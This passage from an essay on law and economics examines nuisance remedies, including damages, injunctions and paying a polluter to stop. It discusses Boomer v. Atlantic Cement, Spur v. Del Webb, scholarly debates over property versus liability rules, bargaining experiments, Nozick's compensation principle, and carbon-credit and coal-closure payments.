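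Courts have sometimes handled the technical side of pollution with more confidence than the Boomer court did. *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases and Their Environmental Significance* (Blumm, 2020) describes an Oregon case of 1963 in which an aluminium plant's fluoride emissions had damaged an orchard. The court let the plaintiffs study the best available controls worldwide at the company's expense. According to *Tort and environmental regulation* (Schorr, 2017), the legal scholar Douglas Kysar argues that regulators may owe much of their sophistication to such lawsuits. Rendleman wants judges to write more detailed and flexible injunctions. On this view, the Boomer court had a better option than closing the plant or letting it pollute for a fee. It could have ordered Atlantic to install particular controls and to add better ones as they appeared.

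### What was the Kinley farm worth?

The Court of Appeals left the trial court free to set new figures for permanent damages. Four of the seven cases settled in September 1970, and the other three went to a new hearing in the spring of 1971. The Boomers then settled, and later so did the Meilaks, who had a house and a truck repair shop. That left only the Kinleys, who had a 283-acre farm. Unlike Farnsworth's litigants, most of these parties settled, but they only had to agree on an amount of money.

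Dunne (1972), in *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co*, describes how the neighbours argued against the usual measure of damages, the loss of market value. They said it belongs in cases where the government takes land for public use. They asked instead for the "contract price", meaning what a company that needs a right over someone's land would have to pay an owner who doesn't want to sell. In effect, they wanted damages equal to what they could have charged the company for giving up an injunction.

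The neighbours' expert put the contract price of the Kinley farm at $918,900. Oscar Boomer, who sold used car parts and repaired car bodies on about eight acres, had asked for $350,000. He said that his two young sons wanted to go into the salvage business, and that the younger, aged 11, could run it for many years before retiring at 65. Another of the neighbours' experts said that he would not sell at market value and would ask two or three times as much.

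Dunne found such prices highly speculative, and as a basis for damages they were, because nobody could check them. But Boomer's answer is a sensible reason for refusing to sell. A father who plans to leave his business to his sons can value it at far more than a stranger would pay, and market value doesn't include the difference.

Market value was not easy to establish either. Appraisers valued the Kinley farm at between $140,000 and $420,500 without the nuisance, and between $25,000 and $185,250 with it. Dunne settled on $265,000 without it and $125,000 with it, and awarded the family $175,000. On appeal, Kane (1973), in *Kinley v. Atlantic Cement Co*, upheld the award, attributing $140,000 to lost market value and $35,000 to harm between 1962 and 1967.

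Herzberg had put the same farm's permanent loss at $70,000, but by Dunne's figures it was $140,000. They agreed that the plant had cost the farm about half its value, but Dunne thought the farm was worth almost twice as much. All the experts said that land in the area had become more valuable since 1962. The farm's permanent loss had therefore doubled in about four years, even though the family testified that the nuisance had not changed.

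Even if Dunne had awarded the full $918,900, Atlantic could have paid it and kept running the plant. Laycock uses the later history of the case to show that an award above the victim's loss can still work as a liability rule.

### What scholars and other courts made of it

Blumm notes that many legal scholars interested in economics welcomed the decision. Joel Dobris defended it, arguing that a society has to tolerate some pollution, just as people do not drive perfectly safe cars that cost a million dollars. Daniel Farber objected that, among third parties, the judges considered the plant's workers but ignored the pollution's effects on the rest of the community.

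Keating (2012), in *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong*, defends the result as fair, whether or not it was efficient. He finds two principles in it. A firm must prevent harm to its neighbours if it can do so without ending or crippling its business, even if prevention costs more than the harm. If it cannot, it must pay for the harm, because it should not profit from an activity while others bear the harm. On this account, Atlantic did nothing wrong by making cement, but would have wronged its neighbours by refusing to pay.

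Keating's defence depends on the harm being unavoidable, and that can change. If a better filter had come on the market in 1975, his first principle would have required Atlantic to install it. But the company had already bought the right to pollute the neighbours' land, so they could no longer sue to make it install the filter. His principles fit repeated damages, or an order that a court can revise, better than the permanent payment the court chose.

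Courts elsewhere, including Indiana's highest court in the gas plant case that Bergan cited, had awarded permanent damages before 1970. New York joined them with *Boomer*. In 1979, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of American law, endorsed damages for serious harm if the defendant could feasibly continue the activity after paying them. Blumm reports that some courts went further and weighed an activity's usefulness in deciding whether it was a nuisance at all. If they found that it was not, the neighbours received neither an injunction nor damages. The judges in *Boomer* considered the plant's usefulness only in choosing the remedy and never doubted that Atlantic had to pay.

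### The harm that nobody priced

Jasen pointed out that fine particles like the plant's were thought to be the most dangerous form of air pollution. He cited congressional hearings that linked polluted air to lung cancer, emphysema, bronchitis and asthma. The $185,000 covered only the lost market value of a few properties. House prices may partly reflect buyers' fears for their health, but the sum did not include harm to people who lived elsewhere in the area.

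Bergan acknowledged that the nuisance might have other consequences and said that public health agencies remained free to act. But the majority refused to close the plant because the harm was small compared with the value of the business, and it had counted only the harm to the eight households that sued. Nobody had estimated the harm to other residents. If illness from the dust had cost 5,000 of them $100 a year each, their total loss would have been $500,000 a year, almost 80 times the $6,420 that the eight households were losing.

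Congress passed the Clean Air Act later that year, but as Blumm explains, its federal emission limits applied mainly to new sources of pollution, while state plans covered existing plants. A resident with asthma who wanted damages from Atlantic would have had to bring her own lawsuit and prove that this plant's dust had made her ill, in a valley with many other cement plants.

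## Do liability rules control harmful side effects better than property rules?

Two judges in *Boomer* gave estimates of the Kinley farm's permanent loss that differed by a factor of two. Krier and Schwab saw such errors as a reason to doubt that damages are generally better than injunctions. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, argued that these errors matter much less than they seem to. They found that damages do better than a property rule for pollution, car accidents and some other important externalities, even when the court knows little about the harm. But they did not think people should be free to take each other's belongings as long as they paid for them.

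### Damages set at the average

Suppose a court must set one rule for many factories whose owners cannot bargain with their neighbours. A day's production is worth between $0 and $100 to the owner, with every amount equally likely, and only the owner knows the amount. A day's smoke does the neighbours either $20 or $60 of harm, with equal probability, regardless of what the production is worth. The court cannot tell the cleaner factories from the dirtier ones, but it knows the average harm is $40.

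| Rule | Which factories run | Average net gain per factory per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on smoke | None | $0 |
| Free right to pollute | All | $10 |
| Damages of $40 | Those worth more than $40 to their owners | $18 |
| Perfect information | Those worth more than the harm they do | $20 |

With a free right to pollute, the average factory produces $50 of benefit and $40 of harm, for a net benefit of $10. If factories must pay $40 in damages, only 60% of them run. They produce $70 of benefit on average, or $30 after subtracting the harm, so the net benefit averaged across all factories is $18 (60% of $30).

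Damages set at the average harm still lead to mistakes. A factory worth $30 that does $20 of harm closes when it should run, and one worth $50 that does $60 of harm runs when it should close. Together these mistakes cost $2 per factory, the gap between $18 and $20.

The damages do so well because they use what the owners know. The court doesn't need to know what production is worth to each owner, because any owner who values it at less than $40 will stop. Under a ban or a free right to pollute, the owner's knowledge doesn't affect the outcome. A tax of $40 a day would work the same way as damages, and Kaplow and Shavell's argument also covers pollution taxes.

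In this example, the court does not need to estimate even the average exactly. Damages of $20 or $60 would still produce a gain of $16, well above the $10 from a free right to pollute.

*Modular liability rules* (Avraham, 2004) considers a similar case in which a polluter and a resident each value the right to the air at anything from 0 to 100. If the resident has an injunction and cannot sell it, the right is worth 50 on average to its holder. If the polluter can take the right by paying damages of 50, he does so half the time, and the average rises to 62.5. Giving the right to whoever values it more would raise the average to 66.67. Damages therefore achieve three quarters of the possible improvement, even though the court knows neither party's valuation.

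The injurer makes the choice in both examples. Avraham also discusses a rule that gives the choice to the resident, who can either stop the pollution or accept a fixed payment for putting up with it. This would appeal to anyone who thinks a right should give its holder control. But it could force a polluter to pay for a right that is worth less to him than the price, and Krier and Schwab had rejected it as unworkable.

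### Why a thief cannot pay and keep the car

Kaplow and Shavell saw a strong case for protecting possessions with property rules. The reasoning behind liability rules might seem to let a thief take a car and pay the average price, since he may value it more than its owner does. But a thief gains the very thing that the owner loses, whereas a cement company gains nothing from the dust on its neighbours' windscreens.

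Suppose cars of a certain model and age are worth $10,000 on average. Well-kept ones are worth $12,000 and neglected ones $8,000, but a court cannot tell them apart. If anyone may take a car by paying the owner $10,000, people will take the well-kept ones. The payment no longer ensures that the taker values the car more than the owner does, because he can profit by finding a car that the court has undervalued. The owner loses $2,000, and the transfer may produce no overall gain.

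Owners who value their things above the average may have to pay off one would-be taker after another. A woman who would not sell her car for less than $15,000 might pay someone to leave it alone, but another person could make the same threat the next day, even with no use for the car. If someone did take it, she could take it back for $10,000, and he could then take it again. Almost anyone could threaten to take her car, whereas a householder usually has only a few polluters nearby.

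The law deals with this by making the penalty so high that taking is not worthwhile. In the factory example, damages of $100 would close every factory, just as a ban would. Kaplow and Shavell therefore treated a liability rule with very high damages as equivalent to a property rule. Calabresi and Melamed's "kicker" works this way, and it would be necessary even if the police caught every thief.

Courts can do the same without the criminal law. In *Property and Property Rules*, Smith (2004) cites *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), a Wisconsin case in which a company moved a trailer home across private land after the owners had refused all its offers. The owners had suffered almost no measurable harm and received only nominal compensation, but the court upheld $100,000 in punitive damages.

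Equally severe penalties would make less sense for accidents, because a driver cannot bargain with his future victims. Smith notes that a heavy penalty might instead lead the driver to take excessive precautions.

### When both sides hide what they would accept

The advantage that Kaplow and Shavell find for damages disappears if bargaining works perfectly, as in Coase's argument. In most disputes between neighbours, bargaining is possible but imperfect. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner thought that when bargaining is easy, the law should make the owner's right nearly absolute, so that anyone who wants it has to negotiate.

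Ayres and Talley argued in *Solomonic Bargaining* (1995) that damages can produce more deals than an absolute right. Their argument starts from the fact that buyers and sellers have private information. A seller has a reason to overstate what she would accept, and a buyer has a reason to understate what he would pay, so they may miss a deal that would have suited both.

In their example, two people each value an entitlement at between $0 and $100, and one can take it from the other by paying $50 in damages. Suppose the entitlement is to clean air, which is worth $90 to a resident, and polluting it is worth $60 to a factory owner. Without a deal, he pollutes and pays her $50, which leaves him with $10 and her with $50. If she instead pays him $15 not to pollute, both are better off, because she has a net gain of $75 and he has $15.

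Now suppose that clean air is worth only $10 to her and polluting is worth $30 to him. He will not pay $50 in damages, so he does not pollute, although the right is worth more to him than to her. But he could buy her permission for $25, which would leave her $15 and him $5 better off.

The polluter can learn something about her valuation from the kind of deal she proposes. She will offer to pay him to stop only if clean air is worth more than $50 to her, and to sell him permission for less than $50 only if it is worth less than that. If she had an injunction instead, she could only sell, so he would learn much less from her asking price. She might also ask for $90 when she would accept $10. With damages of $50, nobody will pay her more than $50 for permission, which limits how far she can exaggerate.

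This works only if both sides know the damages in advance. Ayres and Talley therefore favoured a fixed sum for all victims, and found that fitting damages to each victim's actual loss, as courts usually try to do, can make bargaining worse. The polluter also still has some reasons to lie. If polluting is worth only $30 to him, he may pretend it is worth $60 so that the victim will pay him not to pollute, even though he was not going to anyway.

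Kaplow and Shavell replied in *Do liability rules facilitate bargaining?* (1995) that Ayres and Talley had confused the benefits of bargaining with the advantage that damages have before any bargaining begins. In their example, perfect bargaining would produce $100 of welfare under either rule. Without bargaining, damages produce $90 and a property rule produces $70. If the parties reach half of the worthwhile deals, damages produce $95 and the property rule $85. Damages still produce more welfare, even though bargaining adds only $5 under damages and $15 under the property rule. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that this pattern was typical, though they called it "only a guess".

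Ayres and Talley conceded in *Distinguishing between consensual and nonconsensual advantages of liability rules* that their original example had not separated the two effects. They maintained that damages might also help people trade, and described their result as showing what was possible. Both pairs agreed that Posner was wrong to think property rules always do better when bargaining is cheap.

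The disagreement matters for deciding where damages are most useful. If Kaplow and Shavell are right, the advantage of damages over property rules should be greatest for large, disorganised groups, who can hardly bargain at all. The effect Ayres and Talley described does not help such groups, because it depends on people making each other offers.

Polinsky (1978), in *On the Choice Between Property Rules and Liability Rules*, found that liability rules are not generally better than property rules, even when the parties behave strategically and the court knows everything. This is because liability rules have a limited ability to redistribute income, and he assumed that the authority has no other way to move money between the parties.

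In the factory example, with damages of $40, the neighbours receive as much as they lose on average, and the owners keep the entire gain of $18. A court that wanted to share the gain could raise damages to $60. The owners and the neighbours would then gain $8 each, but the total would fall to $16 because some worthwhile factories would close. The same payment both influences the owner's decision and divides the gain, and the best amount for one purpose may be wrong for the other.

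### What the average leaves out

The law uses property rules widely, which is odd if damages are so effective. A landowner can get an injunction against a trespasser and may win punitive damages, and the trespasser may also have committed a crime. Smith took this gap between theory and practice as a sign that the theory was incomplete.

His explanation starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Suppose an asset has a 75% chance of being worth $100 and a 25% chance of being worth $40. This is risk, because anyone who knows these figures can calculate the asset's expected value, which is $85. Under uncertainty, a court may not know the probabilities or the possible values, or may not have thought of some of the ways people could use the asset, so it is unclear what the court should average.

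In Smith's example, a man buys land because he believes that a rock formation on it will attract tourists in twenty years. If somebody can take the land now and pay damages, the owner must convince a court that his prediction is sound. The court has good reason to be sceptical, since any owner could invent such a story. If the owner instead has to pay the taker not to take the land, he loses part of the reward for his foresight. A property rule lets him wait to see whether the tourists come, and nobody has to value the site as an attraction before then.

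Smith added that when damages are too low, owners who value their property highly will spend money on fences, alarms and secrecy, and takers will spend money looking for things that courts undervalue. A calculation that compares only who ends up with the property leaves out these costs.

Smith reports that Kaplow and Shavell answered the complaint about information in two ways. They thought that courts could easily estimate average harm, and that choosing the right property rule also requires information that is hard to get. A judge who bans the smoke without knowing its value can make a bigger mistake than one who misjudges the damages. Richard Brooks replied that judging which of two people values something more can be easier than judging how much it is worth.

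Smith's argument is most persuasive for land and other things with many possible uses. It is weaker for common injuries, such as a broken arm, because courts and insurers have seen thousands of them. With pollution, a court may be able to estimate how much soot lowers the price of an ordinary house, but a farm like the Kinleys' is much harder to value. Smith thought that scholars had praised *Boomer* too much and that courts should lean more strongly towards injunctions in nuisance cases.

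Richard Epstein went further in 1997 and argued that property rules should generally prevail. According to Smith, Epstein thought paying owners too little is usually a more serious problem than holdouts. He made exceptions for holdouts and for cases where two parties can deal only with each other. But Avraham quotes him as saying that rule four "should disappear from the face of the earth".

Hylton (2005), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, tried to reconcile the two camps. He emphasised subjective value, what a thing is worth to its owner, which property rules protect and damages generally do not. When the law fails to protect subjective value, people invest less in their property, plan less far ahead and spend more on defending what they own. They may also take things from each other. He called these "denormalization" costs, because they arise when people can no longer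 rely on ordinary respect for property.

Hylton then distinguished three levels of transaction costs. When transaction costs are low, the parties always reach a deal, and he preferred a property rule because it avoids the costs of insecurity. Kaplow and Shavell had considered the two rules equally good in this case, but the comparison they relied on did not include those costs.

Hylton preferred damages when transaction costs are too high for the parties to bargain and some takers value the entitlement more than the victims do. If no taker does, he regarded liability rules and property rules as equivalent. They can be equivalent only if damages are high enough to deter every taker.

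At the intermediate level, people can easily meet but often fail to agree because each hides what he would accept. For these cases, Hylton weighed the harm from failed bargains against the harm from leaving subjective value unprotected. He thought failed bargains were the greater harm when a government needs land for a public project, but not in American labour law, which has kept a property rule despite frequent failures to agree.

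Kaplow and Shavell's disagreement with Calabresi and Melamed is partly about labels, as Hylton pointed out. Kaplow and Shavell discussed hidden valuations as a case of low transaction costs, whereas Calabresi and Melamed had counted them as high transaction costs. The claim that damages are better "even when transaction costs are low" can therefore appear to contradict the 1972 article while describing a case in which the article also favored damages.

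### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can help to show whether bargains often fail. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Forest Jourden (1998) asked participants what they would do in two conflicts between profit and environmental protection. One was a dispute between neighbours, and the other concerned the supply of a rare plant. According to Bar-Gill and Engel's summary, people with a property right demanded far more to give it up than others would pay for it. This gap did not appear with low damages, and the results for high damages differed between the two conflicts. Trade was unlikely overall and least likely under a property rule. But the choices were hypothetical, and the environmental setting may have made people reluctant to sell.

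Bar-Gill and Engel (2017), in *How to Protect Entitlements*, removed that setting and used real money. They paired 190 students in Hamburg, making one student in each pair the Owner and the other the Taker. The Owner earned a token by counting the ones in ten tables of ones and zeros. The experimenter would buy the token for 48 units of experimental money from the Owner but only 24 from the Taker, so taking it was always inefficient.

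Under the property rule, a Taker who took the token had to give it back. Under the other six rules, the Taker could keep it after paying damages of 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 30. The Owner could make one offer to pay the Taker not to take it, and the Taker stated in advance the lowest offer he would accept. Each participant made decisions for all seven rules, and the experimenters picked one rule at random to determine the payments.

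Earlier experimenters, including Rachel Croson and Jason Scott Johnston in 2000, had studied how transaction costs and hidden valuations affect bargaining. Bar-Gill and Engel eliminated both by making offers free and letting both participants know what the token was worth to each of them. Under standard theory, the Owner would always keep the token, if necessary by offering the Taker slightly more than the Taker could gain by taking it.

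With damages, the pairs reached a deal in only 38% of cases. Owners made no offer in 23% of cases, and about half of their offers were too low. The Owner still kept the token in 77% of cases, because only 37% of the Takers without a deal took it. Some of that restraint was self-interest, since taking the token left the Taker with no profit when damages were 24 and a loss when they were 30.

Bar-Gill and Engel attributed many of the failed deals to different ideas of fairness. Suppose damages are 18, so that the Taker would gain 6 by taking the token. If the Owner pays the Taker 12 not to take it, they split equally the 24 units that taking would destroy. A payment of 18 makes each of them 12 better off than they would be without a deal, and a payment of 24 leaves both with the same final amount. An Owner who offers 12 in good faith may face a Taker who thinks anything below 24 is unfair.

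Many Takers also asked for more money as damages rose, although taking the token had become less profitable. Bar-Gill and Engel suggest that taking seemed more acceptable to Takers when the Owner would receive better compensation. Many Owners offered less as their protection improved. Weaker protection therefore made deals more likely. Ayres and Talley had thought this possible, but for a different reason.

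This does not mean that weaker protection produced better outcomes, because the property rule always left the token with the Owner, who valued it more, without any need for a deal. The main attraction of damages is that they let an entitlement move to someone who values it more. The experiment could not test this because no Taker valued the token more than the Owner did. It does give a reason to doubt that people will correct a court's mistake by bargaining, even when they know all the relevant figures.

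### When damages do worse than a ban

If bargaining can't be relied on to correct mistakes, the choice depends on how harmful the mistakes are. They do relatively little harm in the factory example because a factory is worth $50 on average and its smoke does only $40 of harm. Suppose the smoke does $90 of harm instead. With damages of $90, one factory in ten would run, for an average gain of 50 cents across all factories. A ban would lose only that 50 cents. If the court mistakenly set damages at $45, more than half of the factories would run, for an average loss of almost $10 across all factories. Where an activity nearly always does more harm than good, a ban is almost as good as perfect damages and much better than damages that are far too low.

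Even if a court estimates the harm correctly, this loss can still occur when injurers do not expect to pay in full. An owner with an even chance of escaping detection treats damages of $90 as if they were $45. Doubling the damages to $180 would restore the incentive, but only for an owner who can pay them, and some harms exceed an injurer's total assets.

Powerful defendants may also avoid paying damages. Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shleifer (2021) modelled a polluter who harms several owners in a place where people can subvert the courts, and they identified conditions under which property rules do better than damages. A company that can influence a judge's estimate of the harm can lose its case and still pollute cheaply. An injunction doesn't require an estimate, although a company with enough influence might ignore the injunction too.

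The example also assumed that a factory's value to its owner is unrelated to how dirty it is. Suppose instead that factories worth more than $50 do $60 of harm and the others do $20, perhaps because the more profitable plants are larger and burn more coal. The average harm is still $40. But damages of $40 now produce a gain of only $10, the same as a free right to pollute, because most of the factories that keep running are dirty. A court could improve on this by charging large plants more, if it knows that their size makes them dirtier.

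Road accidents come much closer to meeting these conditions. Drivers gain nothing from the injuries they cause, insurers have records of many similar crashes, and compulsory insurance often ensures that the victim gets paid. Rose (1997), in *The Shadow of The Cathedral*, argued that accidents had driven Calabresi and Melamed's analysis, even though their article mostly discussed pollution. If a new kind of plant could cause a disaster nobody has yet seen, a court would have no past cases from which to work out the average.

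## Should a hazardous actor be paid to stop?

Under rule four, a court estimates what stopping a hazardous activity would cost the owner, rather than the harm the activity does, and the people exposed decide whether to pay that much to stop it. For a new kind of plant that has never failed, a judge may find it much easier to read the owner's accounts than to estimate the chance of a disaster. But the rule makes people in danger pay the person who endangers them, and owners who expect such payments may make their activities more dangerous to collect them.

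### The feedlot and the retirement town

The best-known example is the Supreme Court of Arizona's *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co* (1972). In 1956, two businesses began feeding cattle in farming country about 15 miles west of Phoenix. Three years later, the developer Del Webb started planning a retirement town, Sun City, nearby and bought 20,000 acres for $15 million. That was $750 an acre, when land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000, according to Collins's *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant* (1973). At the Phoenix price, Webb would have paid about $25 million more.

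Spur Industries bought the feedlots in 1960 and expanded them from 35 acres to 114 by 1962. Webb's first houses were two and a half miles away, but it kept building towards the cattle. One of its executives agreed in testimony that Webb planned to continue until buyers' resistance stopped it. By the end of 1967, the two properties were about 500 feet apart, and Webb complained that flies and smells had made more than 1,300 lots unfit to sell as homes. Spur was feeding up to 30,000 cattle, which produced over a million pounds of wet manure a day. The judges accepted that Spur managed the feedlots well.

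If Webb had been the only victim, the court would have refused to help it because it had knowingly moved next to a feedlot, which lawyers call "coming to the nuisance". But the residents of Sun City were suffering too, and the court thought they could have had the feedlot closed themselves. It therefore upheld a permanent injunction against Spur for the residents' sake, but it also made Webb pay Spur an indemnity, covering a reasonable part of what the feedlot would have to spend to relocate or close.

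The court limited this remedy to cases where a developer foreseeably brings a population into a farming or industrial area and so forces a lawful business to leave. If Spur had set up on the outskirts of a city and the city had grown towards it, Spur would have had to bear the cost itself.

According to press reports from the time, including the News-Sun's *Court picks defendants* (1973), Webb had tried to buy Spur's land before suing, but the talks failed. Spur's lawyer put the possible loss from moving at nearly $2 million, less than a tenth of what Webb had saved by building among farms. The reports also describe pipes that Spur installed in 1970 to release a chemical meant to neutralise the smell, at a cost of $4,000 plus about $12,000 a year. Spur's managers said that they could no longer smell anything in the part of Sun City that the pipes protected, but they had an interest in saying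 so, and the chemical would not have stopped the flies. Still, if the treatment had worked, it would have been far cheaper than moving 30,000 cattle.

Spur left in 1971. The Supreme Court of Arizona sent the case back to the trial court to decide how much Webb owed, but didn't make clear what the sum should cover. Collins noticed that the court referred in one place to a reasonable amount of the cost of moving, and in another to the damages that resulted reasonably and directly from the injunction. The damages could be much larger, since they might include lost profits.

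About 145 residents were also suing Spur for damages, and in February 1973 the same court ruled that Webb would have to pay part of any award because it had encouraged them to move there. Collins thought the residents might not be entitled to anything. They had come to the nuisance, just as Webb had, and the court had excused them only as members of the public.

### Did Webb have a choice?

Scholars usually cite *Spur* as the classic example of rule four, but Krier and Schwab doubted that it quite fits. Under rule four, Webb could have considered the cost and chosen to put up with the feedlot, but the Arizona court ordered Spur to leave and Webb to pay. Nobody had to show that removing the feedlot was worth the cost.

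Giving Webb the choice would not have solved the problem. Suppose that moving cost Spur $2 million, and that the smell cost Webb $1.3 million in sales and caused existing residents discomfort worth another $1 million. Moving the feedlot would be worthwhile, because it would prevent $2.3 million in harm. But Webb would have refused to pay for the move, since it had already sold the residents their houses and had little reason to count their discomfort.

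The residents could have chosen instead, but thousands of them would have had to agree on whether to pay for the activity to stop, and liability rules are meant to avoid that difficulty. Krier and Schwab called this the paradox of rule four.

They proposed an alternative they called the "double reverse twist". The court estimates the harm to the residents and offers the polluter that amount to close. If the polluter stays open, it neither receives nor owes anything. In their example, the harm is $100,000, so a feedlot worth $50,000 to its owner would take the money and close, while one worth $500,000 would stay open. Both outcomes are efficient, and a single firm makes the decision. The court could divide the payment among the residents in proportion to the value of their lots, or charge the developer.

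This approach is ingenious, but it loses the main advantage of rule four for an unfamiliar hazard, because the court again has to estimate the harm. It also pays more to owners who do more harm. If the feedlot doubled its herd and the harm rose to $200,000, the offer would double too.

### Who should pay for cleaner coal?

Calabresi and Melamed's argument for rule four was partly about fairness. They imagined a factory that burns cheap coal and pollutes a very wealthy part of town. The factory employs many low-paid workers and makes a product that mostly poor people buy. The workers might lose their jobs if a court ordered an injunction or damages. If the factory may pollute freely, the jobs are safer, but free riding may keep the homeowners from paying for cleaner coal. Under rule four, the homeowners can require the factory to burn cleaner coal but must pay the extra cost, so the people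 who pay for the better air are those who enjoy it and can afford it.

The argument is stronger if the factory was there before the houses. It is weaker if a rich company's smoke drifts over a poor district. Under rule four, poor families would then have to pay the company's shareholders for clean air.

Even when a change is worth paying for, someone has to divide the cost among the people who benefit. Suppose cleaner coal costs $100,000 a year and there are 200 homeowners. Half of them would gain $1,500 each from cleaner air, and the other half only $100 each, for a total of $160,000. If everyone pays $500, the second group loses $400 each, even though the total gain exceeds the cost. A court could charge people according to what they gain, but then everyone has a reason to understate their gain. If payment is voluntary, too few people may contribute.

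Calabresi and Melamed thought judges would be especially reluctant to charge a person who denied having benefited. Courts rarely make people pay for benefits they did not ask for. Someone who sues over pollution comes forward and tries to prove his loss, whereas a court applying rule four must find the people who gained and make them pay. Legislatures can collect the money more easily because they can tax. For example, when a town buys out an old business that no longer fits the zoning, taxpayers cover the compensation.

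The Arizona court avoided the difficulty because it could make one company pay the full cost. Reynolds, in *Of Time and Feedlots* (1992), describes the remedy as a "compensated injunction" and notes that legal commentators had generally ignored it. Cases with one solvent developer and a blameless polluter are probably too rare for the remedy to become common.

### Nozick's epileptic driver

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people sometimes have a right to be paid for giving up a dangerous activity. His main example was a man with epilepsy who wants to drive and might do so all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid it for their own safety, he has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur in a society where almost everybody else can drive. Nozick thought that the people who become safer should compensate him for this disadvantage.

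Nozick stated this as a general principle of compensation, under which people who forbid actions that only might harm others must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. One objection is that we either have a right to forbid an action and owe nothing, or have no such right and should leave the person alone. Nozick answered that we may have a right to forbid it only on condition that we pay. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this protects the driver with a liability rule.

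The principle does not cover every risky activity. Nozick thought that if a manufacturer's most profitable process was very risky, the factory's neighbours could forbid it without compensating him, because he could still earn a living in other ways, as most people do. Nozick allowed that compensation might be owed if the process were the manufacturer's only possible livelihood. On this view, a large company forbidden to run a dam above a town has no claim to compensation if it can invest elsewhere, but a family whose only possible livelihood is a mill on the same river might have one.

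Nozick also argued that someone who stops endangering another person should receive only enough to make up for the disadvantage of stopping, even if he could have bargained for more. Someone who sells a house may ask for more than the least he would accept, because both sides gain from the sale and may bargain over the gain. But a person who pays someone else not to endanger him is no better off than if the other person had never existed.

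A hazardous actor who planned the activity only to be paid for giving it up should receive nothing. Nozick imagined a neighbour who announces plans for an ugly structure he has no wish to build, solely to sell his promise not to build it. A ban on such deals would leave the buyer no worse off, because the neighbour would then have no reason to build. By contrast, an author who comes across a secret while researching a book may charge for leaving it out, but only as much as he loses in royalties.

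The principle's weak point is the word "disadvantage". Nozick admitted that he had not worked out the principle, and Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, calls the lack of a theory of disadvantage a serious shortcoming. Handfield infers that Nozick must have had an objective standard in mind, one that ignores what the activity means to a particular person. Someone who loves hunting down those who have wronged him is worse off when the state takes over punishment, but Nozick did not count him as disadvantaged. A court applying the principle would therefore have to decide which activities matter in an ordinary life.

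Even a better definition would not settle *Spur*, because the feedlot was certainly harming its neighbours rather than only putting them at risk. Its claim to payment rested on having been there before the town.

### Getting paid to do more harm

Nozick's exception depends on motive, which is hard to prove. An owner who expands his plant in the hope of a bigger payment can say that he was responding to demand.

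Pitchford and Snyder (2007), in *The Identity of the Generator in the Problem of Social Cost*, give an unusually clear example of the behaviour. In the 1870s, the millionaire Charles Crocker wanted to buy a house in San Francisco that his estate surrounded, but its owner, Nicholas Yung, would not sell. Crocker built a wall 40 feet high around three sides of the house, blocking its light and air. Yung still refused to sell, but after his death his heirs sold the house.

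Pitchford and Snyder modelled a subtler version. An airport invests before it knows who will live next door, and later bargains with a homeowner over noise. If the airport has a right to make unlimited noise, it may build a longer runway for larger planes than it would otherwise want, because a noisier airport can charge more for quiet. A homeowner with a right to silence cannot do the same with his house, because silence costs the airport just as much whatever the house is worth.

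They found that, depending on the figures, it can therefore be better to give the airport only a right to damages for reducing its noise (rule four) than a right to set the noise level itself (rule three). The result qualifies Coase's view that harm is reciprocal. Both sides may cause the conflict, but only the side making the noise can make more of it to raise the price it is paid to stop.

Rule four weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because a bigger business usually costs more to close. Spur more than tripled its acreage after Webb started building. It cannot have expanded to collect the indemnity, since no court was known to have ordered one before. But the next feedlot owner would know about *Spur*, and the opinion did not distinguish the pens that predated Sun City from those Spur added later.

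Carbon markets show how large the effect can be. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, and sell them to buyers in rich countries. The trading rules of the time treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He expected buyers to spend about €4.7 billion on these credits, although capturing and destroying the gas would probably cost less than €100 million.

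The mechanism's officials foresaw that factories might make more refrigerant just to destroy the waste. They restricted credits to plants that were already operating in the early 2000s, and capped both the output and the proportion of waste gas that could earn credits. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found that Russian plants in a related scheme produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn credits for the extra. This is strong evidence for the incentive objection, because the increase came when the limit on credits no longer constrained it. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its own carbon market in 2013.

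A fixed baseline would have prevented the Russian increase, as long as officials kept it in place. But it doesn't stop buyers from overpaying. Wara's figures suggest that governments could have paid for the equipment directly at about a fiftieth of the price.

When Germany decided in 2020 to give up coal power by 2038, it promised the two main operators of lignite (brown coal) plants €4.35 billion for closing them, with €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. The government negotiated these sums, and the European Commission questioned whether they were higher than necessary, partly because they depended on estimates of profits far in the future. The Commission approved RWE's payment in 2023.

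Germany held auctions in which operators of hard coal plants bid the payment they would accept to close. In the first, the government was willing to pay up to €165,000 per megawatt, but the average successful bid was about €66,000. The government paid €317 million to close almost 4,800 megawatts. The maximum price fell in later rounds, and operators that waited too long risked being ordered to close without any payment. Competition and the risk of getting nothing discouraged operators from holding out for more. But an auction needs many plants that can replace one another, so it would not have helped with a single feedlot.

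Some of the money went to Moorburg, a large plant in Hamburg that had opened only in 2015. Its owner presumably hadn't planned to close it five years later, but if investors learn that governments will buy them out, they have less reason to avoid hazardous businesses.

Suppose a plant costs $10 million to build and would bring in $30 million over its life. If the state pays $30 million to close it, someone can profit by building a plant that never runs. If the state refunds only the $10 million, no one profits by building a plant just to have it closed, but an investor still risks little by building one. The state can remove that protection for later investors by setting a cut-off date. It refunds what owners spent before the danger became known, and announces that it will pay nothing for anything they build afterwards. In *Spur*, a court could have chosen May 1959, when Webb began planning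 the town, and made Webb pay only for the feedlot's original 35 acres.

### When the state may pay nothing

A government can avoid these incentives by banning the activity without compensation. The United States Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but courts have long held that banning a harmful use is different from taking property.

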